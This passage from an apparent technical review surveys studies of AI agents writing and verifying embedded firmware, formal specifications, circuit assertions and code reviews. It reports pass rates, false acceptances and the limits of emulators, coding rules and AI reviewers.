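3. With active testing, the agent sets the ultraviolet input to 1,500 and the ambient input to 49,380. Two seconds later the program still prints 0 for ultraviolet. The agent traces this to the control bit, corrects it, and runs the test again to confirm that the program now prints 1,500.

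The benefit of active testing depended on where a task's input came from. For attempts that failed with only a compiler, the table shows the share that passed at each higher level of access.

| Source of the input | Passed with logs | Passed with active testing |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue sensor | 29% | 83% |
| Button or serial command | 34% | 63% |
| Sensor on a digital bus | 43% | 64% |
| Another device on a network | 21% | 27% |

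When agents had access to logs, 7.1% of all tasks went from failing to passing and 6.1% went from passing to failing. Zhao and colleagues say that idle readings misled the agents into breaking working code. That probably happened in some cases, but each level was a fresh attempt, and a model that passes about 80% of the time will pass and fail somewhat different tasks on each attempt. Chance could therefore account for much of the change. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gain from active testing, which appeared for every model on every combination of processor and framework.

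When models had only a compiler, the share of compiled programs that failed varied widely by model, from 6.7% to 39.0%. Two open-weight models failed 73% of the tasks on Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of all tasks with active testing, for about three cents per task.

Even with active testing, about one attempt in nine failed. The researchers examined 501 of these failures and found that the agent had tested its program with changing inputs in 96.8% of them. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. In another 34.9%, it had tried only normal inputs and never the one that caused the failure. So an engineer who asks an agent whether it has tested its work will nearly always get a truthful yes, even when the firmware is broken.

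AI also wrote most of the benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol built the tasks and the hidden tests, a model from a different family reviewed them, and people spent an average of 4.6 minutes on each task. GPT-6.1 Sol also got the highest score, which is a little awkward because it may read an ambiguous instruction the same way when building a task and when attempting it. To expose bad tests, the researchers had other models attempt the tasks blind. In a sample of 26 tasks, this led to 58 fixes on the first board, 52 of them to the tests. Some tests had been accepting constant or out-of-date outputs.

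### What weaker checks accept

Zhao and colleagues also applied the acceptance rules of two earlier systems. One rule accepts any program that compiles. Of the programs it accepted, between 29.0% and 38.7% failed the hardware tests, depending on the processor. Under the other rule, the AI model adds print statements to its own program, and the program is accepted or rejected based on the printed log. The log can be wrong, because a program can print "power cut" while driving the wrong pin. Between 24.9% and 37.6% of the programs this rule accepted were broken, only slightly better than the first rule.

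These figures are the share of accepted firmware that is broken. The paper mislabels them as the share of broken firmware that gets accepted, which is far higher when the only check is whether the code compiles. In the attempts with only a compiler, about 960 programs were faulty and only 12 of them failed to compile, so the compiler caught roughly one faulty program in eighty.

### Emulators and real boards

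The EmbedGym researchers compared the emulators with real hardware by running 60 programs on physical boards, one passing and one failing program for each of 30 tasks. The results agreed for 59 programs. The other program was meant to show a compass direction but read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to the datasheet, the sensor holds its readings until all three axes have been read, so the emulated compass froze. The faulty program worked on the physical board because the board had a clone of the sensor that lacks this lock.

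That mismatch counts partly in the emulator's favor, because a team that tested only on the board would have shipped a program that failed once the factory switched to the original part. The more worrying mismatch, in which a program passes in emulation and fails on the board, didn't occur in 30 trials, but its true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing means running firmware on the real processor while a person or a test rig works its inputs. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it throughout *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, with 42 tasks on each of three boards and a person checking every result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each program in a single pass. Of the 126 programs, 87 worked, 11 failed to compile, and 28 compiled but misbehaved on the board. So 24% of the compiled programs were faulty, which is close to EmbedGym's 19.9%,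 though the models and methods differ. As in EmbedGym, the familiar Arduino framework gave the best results, with 37 of 42 programs correct, against 24 for Zephyr.

When the model was given short notes by human experts on each part and framework, 120 of the 126 worked. Notes that an AI model had written from memory lowered the total slightly, to 84. The experts had seen the model fail on these same tasks before writing their notes, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller. One task failed on every attempt even with expert notes, because a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt board unstable. No change to the firmware could have fixed that, and an emulator that doesn't model the supply voltage would not have revealed it.

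Physical testing is slow, and the evaluation took about 100 hours of human work. If nobody changes the inputs, it also misses the same faults as reading logs, since a real ultraviolet sensor on an indoor bench reads zero too. A safety-critical device needs testing both on an emulator, which can supply thousands of combinations of inputs overnight, and on the real board, which exposes electrical problems and departures from the datasheet.

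Simulators have improved a good deal. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an online simulator that had to hold each state for at least two seconds, so it could not have distinguished a 500 ms cutoff from a 1,500 ms one. EmbedGym times its inputs and checks to within a tenth of a millisecond. Models have also improved since *EmbedAgent*, in which the best one, DeepSeek-R1, got only 55.6% of simple Arduino tasks right at the first attempt.

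### Control tasks with interlocks

Most of these tasks involve reading a sensor or driving a display. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) uses five industrial control tasks that are closer to safety work. In the simplest, a controller filling a tank must turn the pump on when the level is below 30, turn it off when the level is above 80, and keep the last safe setting in between. It must also turn the pump off if the sensor sends no valid reading for more than a second. Another task is an interlock for a pressure vessel, which must vent whenever its door is open or either of its two sensors has yet to report.

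In the main experiment, agents could run their firmware against a simulated plant and write their own tests, but got no information from the hidden tests. The strongest model, gpt-5.4, passed 14 of 15 runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be between about 70% and 99%. The best model that ran on a local graphics card passed 9 of 15.

Being able to test their work barely helped these agents. Across all seven models, 37 of 105 runs passed when the agent had to submit its first version untested, and 39 passed when it could test first. When the agent got feedback from the hidden tests on what was wrong and could resubmit, 56 passed.

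This seems to conflict with EmbedGym, where active testing clearly helped. The samples are small and several of the models were weak, but the difference may also come from the kind of mistake. The agent can see a wrong control bit as soon as it changes the input, but an overlooked requirement is a common-cause error because the agent probably leaves it out of its tests too. García-Carrasco and colleagues call the result a "false green". In the tank task, for example, the agent might test a low level and a high level, see both pass, and never try the middle band or the timeout.

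The simulated plants exchange lines of text with the firmware instead of real electrical signals. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out sensor jitter, communication delays, voltage and timing disturbances during start-up, and watchdogs (timers that restart a processor when its program hangs).

### Memory errors and races

Most firmware is written in C or C++, which let a program write past the end of a buffer. On a small processor without memory protection, such a write can silently change a neighbouring variable, perhaps the interlock's power limit.

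*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 AI-written C++ programs with 1,695 human-written ones for the same programming-contest problems. The researchers compiled the programs with checks that report bad memory accesses and undefined arithmetic at run time. These checks caught errors in 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Among programs that the researchers could run on at least one test input, the rates were 15.5% and 4.3%. Buffer overflows in dynamically allocated memory were about ten times as common in the AI code.

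The comparison somewhat favors the human programs, because contest judges had already accepted them, while the AI programs were first drafts. After adjusting for length and the share of tests passed, Mahmud and colleagues still found that AI code had about twice the odds of an error. The three models were older open-weight models, and contest programs aren't firmware, so the ratio may not hold for current models writing device code.

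The disagreement between tools is probably more useful to an engineer. Static analysers look for suspicious patterns without running the program. One flagged AI and human code about equally often, and another flagged human code roughly twice as often as AI code. A team that relied on either would have concluded that the AI code was at least as safe. A third kind of tool, which tries to prove that no error can occur within a limited number of steps, was inconclusive for about 60% of the programs. It flagged only 120 of the 657 that had failed when they ran.

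These errors are also common in studies of code closer to firmware, but those studies are less informative about the rate. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) used 5,000 C tasks chosen to provoke weaknesses that matter in embedded systems. CodeLlama 7B, a small and old model, produced security defects in 49% of cases, and feedback from analysis tools reduced this to 19%.

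In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4 write networking and control tasks for FreeRTOS, a small operating system that runs several tasks in turn. They found buffer overflows, races and missed deadlines. The model repaired the races by adding locks, which let only one task at a time use the shared data. With help from specialised AI agents, it fixed 92.4% of the flaws found, up from 67.3% without them. That percentage excludes undetected flaws. The search consisted mainly of sending random inputs and scanning the logs for words such as "overflow", so it would miss a race that corrupts a value without printing anything.

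### Coding rules for critical software

Makers of critical systems often require code to follow the MISRA rules, named after the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. The rules forbid or discourage parts of C and C++ that are ambiguous or easy to misuse, such as certain conversions between number types. Whether code follows the rules doesn't determine whether it works correctly.

The studies of AI code and MISRA are small, and the models in them are now at least a year old. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (Umer, 2025) tested five free chatbots with a single request for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA's 2008 C++ rules. All five programs broke the rules, with 13 to 67 violations each in 52 to 69 lines of code. The counts are easy to misread, because 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, and the program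 with the fewest violations did not compile.

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a student's technical report, covers 36 files that six AI tools wrote in December 2025. For a simple checksum, the tools averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations of the 2012 C rules. For an encoding method that requires careful buffer handling, they averaged between 1.0 and 15.4. About half of the violations in the harder task were of one advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit. Three were of a far more important rule, against computing invalid memory addresses. Claude had the fewest violations on this task, but only one of its three programs worked, while all three of ChatGPT's worked, with an average of 5.3 violations.

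Prompts can remove many MISRA violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a test of four models on 26 tasks, with 20 runs per condition. Without a list of rules in the prompt, the models averaged between 23 and 29 violations per thousand lines. Listing the three to ten rules that each model broke most often reduced this by 44–83%, although in two cases the share of working programs also fell.

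A low count of rule violations is still weak evidence of good code. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran simple pattern checkers, inspired by MISRA and another automotive standard, on 822 functions from the car-parts maker AUMOVIO. AI-written C scored better than the C AUMOVIO's engineers had already shipped. The researchers attributed this to how the checkers score code rather than to better quality.

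### What the tests leave out

None of these studies establishes worst-case timing. Abtahi and Azim report a "worst-case execution time" of 8.6 ms, but this is only the longest run they observed. The true worst case might occur only when the longest possible message arrives just as two interrupts fire, and tests may never produce that combination. They also acknowledge that an emulated processor can't fully reproduce the timing of a real one.

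The benchmarks also mostly leave out rare hardware faults. The control tasks come closest, with sensors that stop sending data or send nonsense. They don't cover a dip in the supply voltage, a flipped bit in memory, or a relay whose contacts have welded shut, although a safeguard may have to work during such a fault. EmbedGym and the closed-loop benchmark also don't report how much of each program their tests executed, a measurement that avionics rules require for critical software.

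Short tests also reveal little about how firmware will behave over years of operation. Suppose the interlock receives four messages a second, and the drafted firmware stores the sequence number in 16 bits. After about four and a half hours, the number passes 65,535 and returns to zero. If the firmware accepts only rising numbers, it then rejects every genuine message as a replay, and the rack shuts down. With 24 bits, the same fault would take about seven weeks to appear.

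## Do AI-written specifications say what the engineer meant?

AI-written specifications often don't match what the engineer meant, at least when they are in a formal language and the model writing them can see faulty code. Engineers turn to formal specifications when tests aren't enough. For example, the interlock's 24-bit sequence number takes seven weeks to run out, and an ordinary test won't run that long. A program called a verifier can instead try to prove that code meets its specification for every permitted input. But as the interlock's bracket error showed, if the specification is wrong, such a proof doesn't establish that the code does what the engineer meant.

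### What a formal specification contains

Suppose the interlock's rack has several power sensors, and the firmware compares the highest reading with the authorised limit. Five lines of C find the highest of `n` readings:

```
int highest(int n, int a[n]) {
  int m = a[0];
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
  return m; }
```

A precondition states what must be true when the function starts. Here `n` must be at least 1, or there is no first reading. A postcondition relates the result to the input. The result must be at least as large as every reading and equal to one of them.

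A loop invariant is a statement that holds before every pass of the loop and after the last one. In this function, the invariant is that `m` is the highest of the first `i` readings. It is true at the start, when `i` is 1 and `m` is the first reading, and each pass keeps it true. The loop ends when `i` reaches `n`, so `m` is then the highest of all the readings. This reasoning works for any number of sensors, so the verifier doesn't need to run the function.

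A specification can fail in three ways:

- It can be wrong. If the postcondition describes the lowest reading, the correct function fails verification, and the engineer at least learns that something doesn't fit.
- It can be too weak. If the postcondition requires only that the result equal one of the readings, a function that always returns the first reading passes, and the interlock ignores every other sensor.
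- It can copy a fault from the code. Suppose the loop stops at `n - 1` and skips the last sensor. A model that reads this loop might write that the result is the highest of the first `n - 1` readings. The faulty function then passes, because the specification has the same fault.

An overly narrow precondition also weakens a specification. If it limits `n` to 4, the proof doesn't cover a rack with six sensors.

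### Specifications for faulty programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested the specifications that models write when they can't assume the code is right. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models each received a problem description and a program, without being told whether the program worked, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a formal language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

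A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification, but so will a nonsensical one. To tell them apart, the researchers turned each specification into checks that run alongside the program, then ran both on up to 40 of the contest's tests, favouring those the program gets wrong. When verification failed, they classed the specification as faithful if its checks rejected more than 40% of the wrong answers, and as wrong otherwise. When verification succeeded, they classed it as weak if its checks accepted most wrong answers and nearly all right ones, and as misled otherwise. The table shows the results for the 903 faulty programs.

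| Model | Faithful | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Unclassified | Invalid ACSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 | 413 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the others but only slightly more faithful specifications. Many of its specifications were too complex for the run-time checks, and some of the 303 unclassified ones may well be faithful. None of those 303 let a faulty program pass verification.

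The automatic sorting is approximate. A specification can count as "faithful" even if it also rejects right answers, so an absurdly strict one could qualify. The distinction between misled and weak is even less reliable, because run-time checks can't easily separate the two. A program that provably meets a specification should pass those checks on every permitted input, whether the specification is copied from the code or vague. But when people sorted 150 of the specifications by hand, they found 48 misled and 27 weak, close to the automatic counts of 45 and 30. They also found 41 faithful ones, compared with 29 by the automatic method.

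Misled and weak specifications together let through 33 faulty programs for GPT-5.5, 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 for GPT-5.4-mini, or between 4% and 9% of all the faulty programs tested. Few correct programs passed either, only 126 of 500 with GPT-5.5's specifications and 73 of 500 with GPT-5.4-mini's. If half of the programs an engineer submits were faulty, then at these rates about one in eight of those that passed would be faulty with GPT-5.5, and nearly two in five with GPT-5.4-mini.

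Only 193 of the faulty programs had no loops, but they accounted for about two thirds of the false acceptances. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let through about a third of these programs (63). When a program had loops, the verifier usually couldn't finish a proof, so it rejected faulty and correct programs alike. Better proof tools could therefore make false acceptances more common, unless the specifications improve too.

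Copying the code into the specification can also raise the pass rate. Models got 22.7% of correct programs verified when they saw only the code, and 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. In one problem, the program must compute the number of cells in a diamond shape, where each size is defined by adding cells to the previous one. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n−1)+1, into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once because it compared the formula with itself. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 wrote out the step-by-step definition, which is closer to the problem statement, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

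Repeated revision helped somewhat. In the researchers' method, the model first worked out preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It then wrote the full specification with access to the code and revised it up to three times, using the verifier's output and an AI judge's opinion on whether to continue. The share of faithful specifications rose from 24.6% to 32.2% for GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 26.0% to 27.8% for GPT-5.5, which did best after one revision and then got worse. When the code is wrong, a proof may fail because the specification is correct, and a model that keeps revising can then make the specification wrong.

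Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures probably understate what they can do. But contest problems are short and unusually explicit, and models would have more to misread in industrial requirements.

AI-written formal specifications also score low on other tests, but a low score can reflect the difficulty of proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models specify 164 small programming tasks in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification passed if a model could prove that it allowed the known right answers and could not prove that it allowed any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%. However, the same model could confirm the right answers for only 30.5% of the specifications experts wrote by hand, so most of the failures may be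 due to failed proofs rather than bad specifications.

### Assertions for circuits

Chip designers write many of their specifications as assertions, which are statements about signals that must be true at every clock tick. For example, an assertion for the interlock might be that the relay opens on the tick after the timer reaches 500,000.

Models also copy faults from a design into assertions. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) had a model write assertions from the RTL of a four-bit adder with a mistake in its carry logic. Only 5 of the 14 assertions held on a correct adder, so an engineer who used them all would be checking the circuit partly against its own mistake.

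When the model works from the written specification instead, it may invent signal names. An assertion of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically if A never happens, and A never happens if A refers to a signal that the circuit doesn't have. Engineers call such an assertion vacuous. Mali and Karfa ran two assertion-writing systems on two designs and found that 22–33% of the assertions were vacuous. The usual coverage scores still looked good, at 70–86% on one standard measure.

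AI-written assertions often check very little of a circuit, even when they are valid and all pass. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had six models write assertions for 83 real designs from the specifications alone. The researchers kept the assertions that held on the correct design and tested them on copies with one planted bug each. The best model's assertions were valid code 95% of the time, but a typical run of any of the six models caught only 5–12% of the bugs. Combining three runs raised the best result to 18.5%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones presumably do better.

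*AssertLLM2* also includes tests in which the model is given the faulty RTL alongside the specification. Adding the RTL helped on some designs, such as a small cipher, where the model could detect the discrepancy and write an assertion to target it. It made the results much worse on larger designs, including a processor. Wu, Fang and their co-authors suggest that the model follows the code when it can't locate the fault.

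Hardware designs often have no written security specification, so *CHARGE* (Tan and Sturton, 2026) uses a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses instead. The system uses the catalogue to identify what needs protecting in a circuit, states in English how it should behave, and then writes the assertions. On one chip with 14 known bugs, it caught 11 with each of three models, while the same models caught between 1 and 6 when simply told to write assertions for a given weakness. Across three chips, it caught 27 of 42 bugs. In three of the misses, the faulty code had led the model to a wrong rule. In one of them, the controller lacked a step it should have been able to take, and the model concluded that the step was forbidden.

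People make these mistakes as well. Tan and Sturton found three errors in the human-written assertions they used for comparison. Two of those assertions checked for a result in the same tick as its cause instead of one tick later.

### Requirements in ordinary language

AI models also draft requirements, and checking a circuit or firmware against its requirements cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong or missing. Some early results were encouraging. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 and an open model wrote software requirements about as complete and consistent as those of entry-level engineers.

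Clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), most of the small, older models tested scored 4 or 5 for the clarity of their specifications but only 2 or 3 for fidelity. Omissions are hard to notice because everything on the page may be right. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a system that missed 28 of 71 individual requirements when extracting them from informal documents.

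Safety requirements depend on judgments about risk. Carmakers grade each hazard by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily the driver could stay in control. A standard table converts these three grades into a safety level from A to D, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this work, using 3,000 cases from car industry projects, all involving a car accelerating when it shouldn't. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly and wrote plausible accounts of the danger, but the best model got the safety level right only 53% of the time.

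Many of the errors underrated the hazard, which is dangerous because everything built to control that hazard then gets less checking. When the models answered from three worked examples, they graded 14.9% of the hazards that needed a safety level as needing none. When the prompt also told them to write out their reasoning first, this rose to 41.0%. In the study's data, certified engineers agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so differences in judgment don't explain most of the models' errors.

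Another approach is to recover the specification after the code exists. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a system at Meta that reads AI-written code, along with the conversation that produced it, and writes a specification in English. A second model then rebuilds the program from that specification alone. Over 72 projects, the rebuilt programs averaged 5.06 out of 6 for agreement with the originals and the developers' conversations, and 5.74 after the system revised the specifications.

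This is a good test of completeness. In one example, the developer's summary of a change didn't distinguish a failed read from a failed deletion, and the rebuilt program confused the two. But the system treats everything the developer accepted as intended. If the original code has a fault the developer never noticed, the specification may describe the fault as a requirement, and the rebuilt program will score well for reproducing it.

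### Comparing a specification with the requirement

Having a model formalize a requirement several times can reveal ambiguity. Hall and Eiers (2026) do this for medical devices in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, using a program called a solver to check whether the resulting formulas are equivalent. For the interlock's requirement, some formulas would probably require cutting the power when permission lapses in service mode and others would not, and the solver would report the conflict. If the model misreads the requirement the same way every time, the solver will not detect the error.

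*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) translates in the opposite direction, from the formal specification into plain English. One model writes the translation without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the two to check whether they mean the same thing. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the formal specification describes removing the last. Verification passes because the code also removes the last element. The first model's translation describes the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second model flags the mismatch with the requirement.

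The researchers tested *claimcheck* on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. In about 57% of the pairs, the formal statement was faithful to the requirement. Their score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. A single model given both texts scored 80–84%. It scored 83–89% when also given a list of harmless rewordings and common mismatches. *claimcheck*, which also uses such lists, scored 88–93%.

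Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms, which aren't the priority in safety work. For program specifications in the language Dafny, *claimcheck* raised fewer false alarms and caught 94.5% of the unfaithful specifications, up from 92.3%. For mathematical statements in Lean, it accepted far more of the faithful ones but caught only 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, down from 95.9%, so the share it missed nearly tripled.

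The benefit of a separate translation also shrinks as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with the list scored 92–96%, and a two-step version in which the judge also saw the formal text scored within a point of that. Most of the unfaithful statements in the benchmark are deliberate alterations, many of them simple negations, which are easier to catch than a model's own subtle errors. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on statements a model had written itself, in which translating back did clearly worse than judging directly.

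Published benchmarks that many researchers use still contain errors of this kind. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems in Lean. Automatic checks of 13 versions of these collections, containing about 10,000 problems, produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases, the checks proved that something was wrong, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Exactly half of the 398 are uses of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, all in one benchmark. The totals can't be read as error rates, because the versions overlap heavily and many findings are only warnings.

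Some of the faults would be just as easy to make in engineering. When Lean subtracts whole numbers that can't be negative, it replaces any negative result with zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a model uses such numbers to formalize the interlock's power limit as "limit − power ≥ 0". The statement looks right but is true at any power, so proving it gives no protection.

Faulty statements distorted scores in both directions. Two provers solved none of 20 flawed problems, but solved 3 and 2 of them after the researchers corrected the statements. In the other direction, an AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to be trivial.

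AI models can help look for such faults, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right. Help from a model can also make a person less careful. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students look for flaws in requirements with and without ChatGPT, and the students were less accurate with it. The students were beginners using older models, so the result may not hold for experienced engineers.

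### What the writer should see

The evidence favours controlling what a model can see while it writes a specification, but hiding the code makes the specification harder to use. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes this trade-off for circuits, where assertions written before the RTL exists are more independent but harder to connect to real signals and exact timing. In the C study, models that saw only the requirement and the first line of the function, with its name and inputs, got 9.3% of correct programs verified, half the rate of models that also saw the code.

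A compromise is to show the model the names but not the behaviour. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), the model that writes assertions can look up how the RTL declares a signal, but the lookup tool never returns the logic that drives it. The model also receives an RTL excerpt, which it may use for names, structure and the conditions under which a rule applies. It must take the required behaviour from the specification and record what it took from the excerpt.

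For software, a person, or less preferably a model, could write the preconditions and postconditions without seeing the code. These conditions would have to stay fixed unless a person approved a change. A separate model that sees the code could then add the loop invariants. This is fairly safe because the verifier has to prove each invariant too, so a false one makes the proof fail. The repair method in the C study also began with the requirement alone, but it let the model change the preconditions and postconditions after seeing the code.

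For the interlock, a model given only the requirement and the signal names would have no basis for writing that the timer stays at zero while `valid` is high. It could still misinterpret the service-mode clause, because the English wording is itself ambiguous.

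## Can human or AI reviewers catch the errors that remain?

In small circuits, AI reviewers catch nearly all the faults that a testbench would also catch. But in a recent software study, the best reviewer accepted 45% of the faults that had already passed ordinary tests. Review still matters because reviewers can check whether a design serves its purpose. A reviewer who knows why the interlock exists might object that service mode disables the cutoff, even though the circuit matches its specification.

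### AI reviewers and small circuits

*RTLReviewBench*, from November 2026, contains 114 pairs of Verilog modules. Both modules in a pair compile and were written to the same specification, but only one is correct. In 97 pairs the fault is a real mistake by an AI model, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it by hand. The reviewing model receives the specification and one module at a time, and judges whether the module is correct without running a simulation.

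In the study, 11 of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. The models differed far more in how many correct modules they rejected, as the results for these seven show.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended reasoning | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
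| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The first column means little without the second, because a reviewer that rejected every module would never accept a fault. GPT-4.1 catches 98% of the faults partly because it rejects most modules, including more than half of the correct ones. Reviewers often rejected correct modules because they misapplied Verilog rules, invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to newer but legal syntax. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a multiplier because it wrongly concluded that shifting a four-bit number would lose the upper bits. The circuit keeps those bits because Verilog takes the width of the destination into account, and the destination here has eight bits.

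Some correct rejections also had false explanations. The study checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% named the real fault. AI judges marked 50 explanations as false claims, and a person confirmed 48 of them. In one faulty module, the circuit resets immediately, although the specification requires every change to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected this module but blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who looked up the syntax would find it legal and might then approve the module.

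AI reviewers catch planted faults more easily than real ones. For 42 of the designs, the researchers also had an artificial fault, made by a single small change such as swapping an operator. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. This is probably because a swapped operator looks odd in otherwise good code, whereas an AI model's own mistake sits in code that the model wrote to look right, though the study didn't test this. A team that tests its reviewer with planted faults will probably overestimate how well it catches real ones.

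Asking the same model to repeat its review doesn't help. Three models each reviewed every module five times, and the researchers took each model's majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points, because all five verdicts agreed on 93–94% of the modules. Voting removes random errors, but the models' errors are mostly systematic.

The weaker reviewers were much more accurate when they wrote their reasons before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. With the verdict first, a model sometimes declared a module correct and then found a fault while explaining why. But writing the reasons first also led the weaker reviewers to accept more faulty modules, a problem for safety work that overall accuracy doesn't show. GPT-4.1's false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.6% to 14.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got better at both catching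 faulty modules and accepting correct ones, missing no faults and rejecting 3.5% of the correct modules.

### What a good reviewer would let through

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 modules and 92 are faulty, the same error rate as Opus 4.6 on VerilogEval. Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning, then reviews them all at the rates in the table.

- Faulty modules accepted: 92 × 2.6% ≈ 2
- Faulty modules rejected: about 90
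- Correct modules rejected: 908 × 1.8% ≈ 16
- Correct modules accepted: about 892

Review reduces the share of faulty modules from 9.2% to about 0.3%, and about 15% of the rejections are false alarms. If review always worked this well, errors in small modules would be a minor concern.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates would be the same on these modules and that Opus's mistakes are as easy to spot as those in the benchmark. The false acceptance rate is based on only three misses in 114, so the true rate could be as high as 7.5%, which would let about seven faulty modules through. The benchmark's real faults come from Qwen2.5-Coder, a much weaker model, and Opus's rarer mistakes are probably subtler. About 27 of the 92 faulty modules wouldn't compile, so a reviewer wouldn't need to see them. The benchmark's modules are also short, at 134 lines or fewer, and the reviewers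 may have seen many of the reference designs in training.

A bigger problem is that *RTLReviewBench* counts a module as faulty only if it fails a testbench. An engineer who had that testbench could find the same faulty modules by running it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well a reviewer finds the faults that a testbench misses.

### Faults that pass the tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied that harder problem in ordinary software. They collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but the researchers found that 55 were wrong by applying stricter tests or comparing them closely with the official fix. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. Unlike the circuit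 reviewers, the models could run the code and write their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches that the models accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Haiku 5.5, which missed about 3% of the faulty circuits, accepted at least half of the wrong patches at every setting. The two studies use different languages and program sizes, so testing can't account for the whole gap. But one would expect a gap in this direction, since tests remove many of the faults that are easy to see.

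The labels in the Django study are uncertain because the stricter tests come from the official fix and may test for behaviour that the original bug report didn't require. An AI model judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, and didn't require it for 32, so some of the acceptances counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Without those 32 patches, the sample was too small to establish that high effort works better than low effort.

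Safety requirements can be real even when they are unwritten, like the security protections that circuit descriptions tend to leave out, and reviewers can't enforce rules they don't know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes two small experiments in which Claude reviewed code from its own model family. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. When bugs broke rules that the code doesn't reveal, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the rule. One of these bugs called for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, and nothing in the code showed that either one should have been enough.

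Suppose testing has reduced the number of faulty modules from 92 in 1,000 to 20, and Opus 5.5 reviews circuits as well as it reviewed Django patches at high effort. It would accept 9 of the 20 faulty modules and reject about 56 correct ones, so only 11 of its roughly 67 rejections would point to a real fault. These numbers are only illustrative, but the better the earlier checks are, the larger the share of a reviewer's rejections that will be mistaken.

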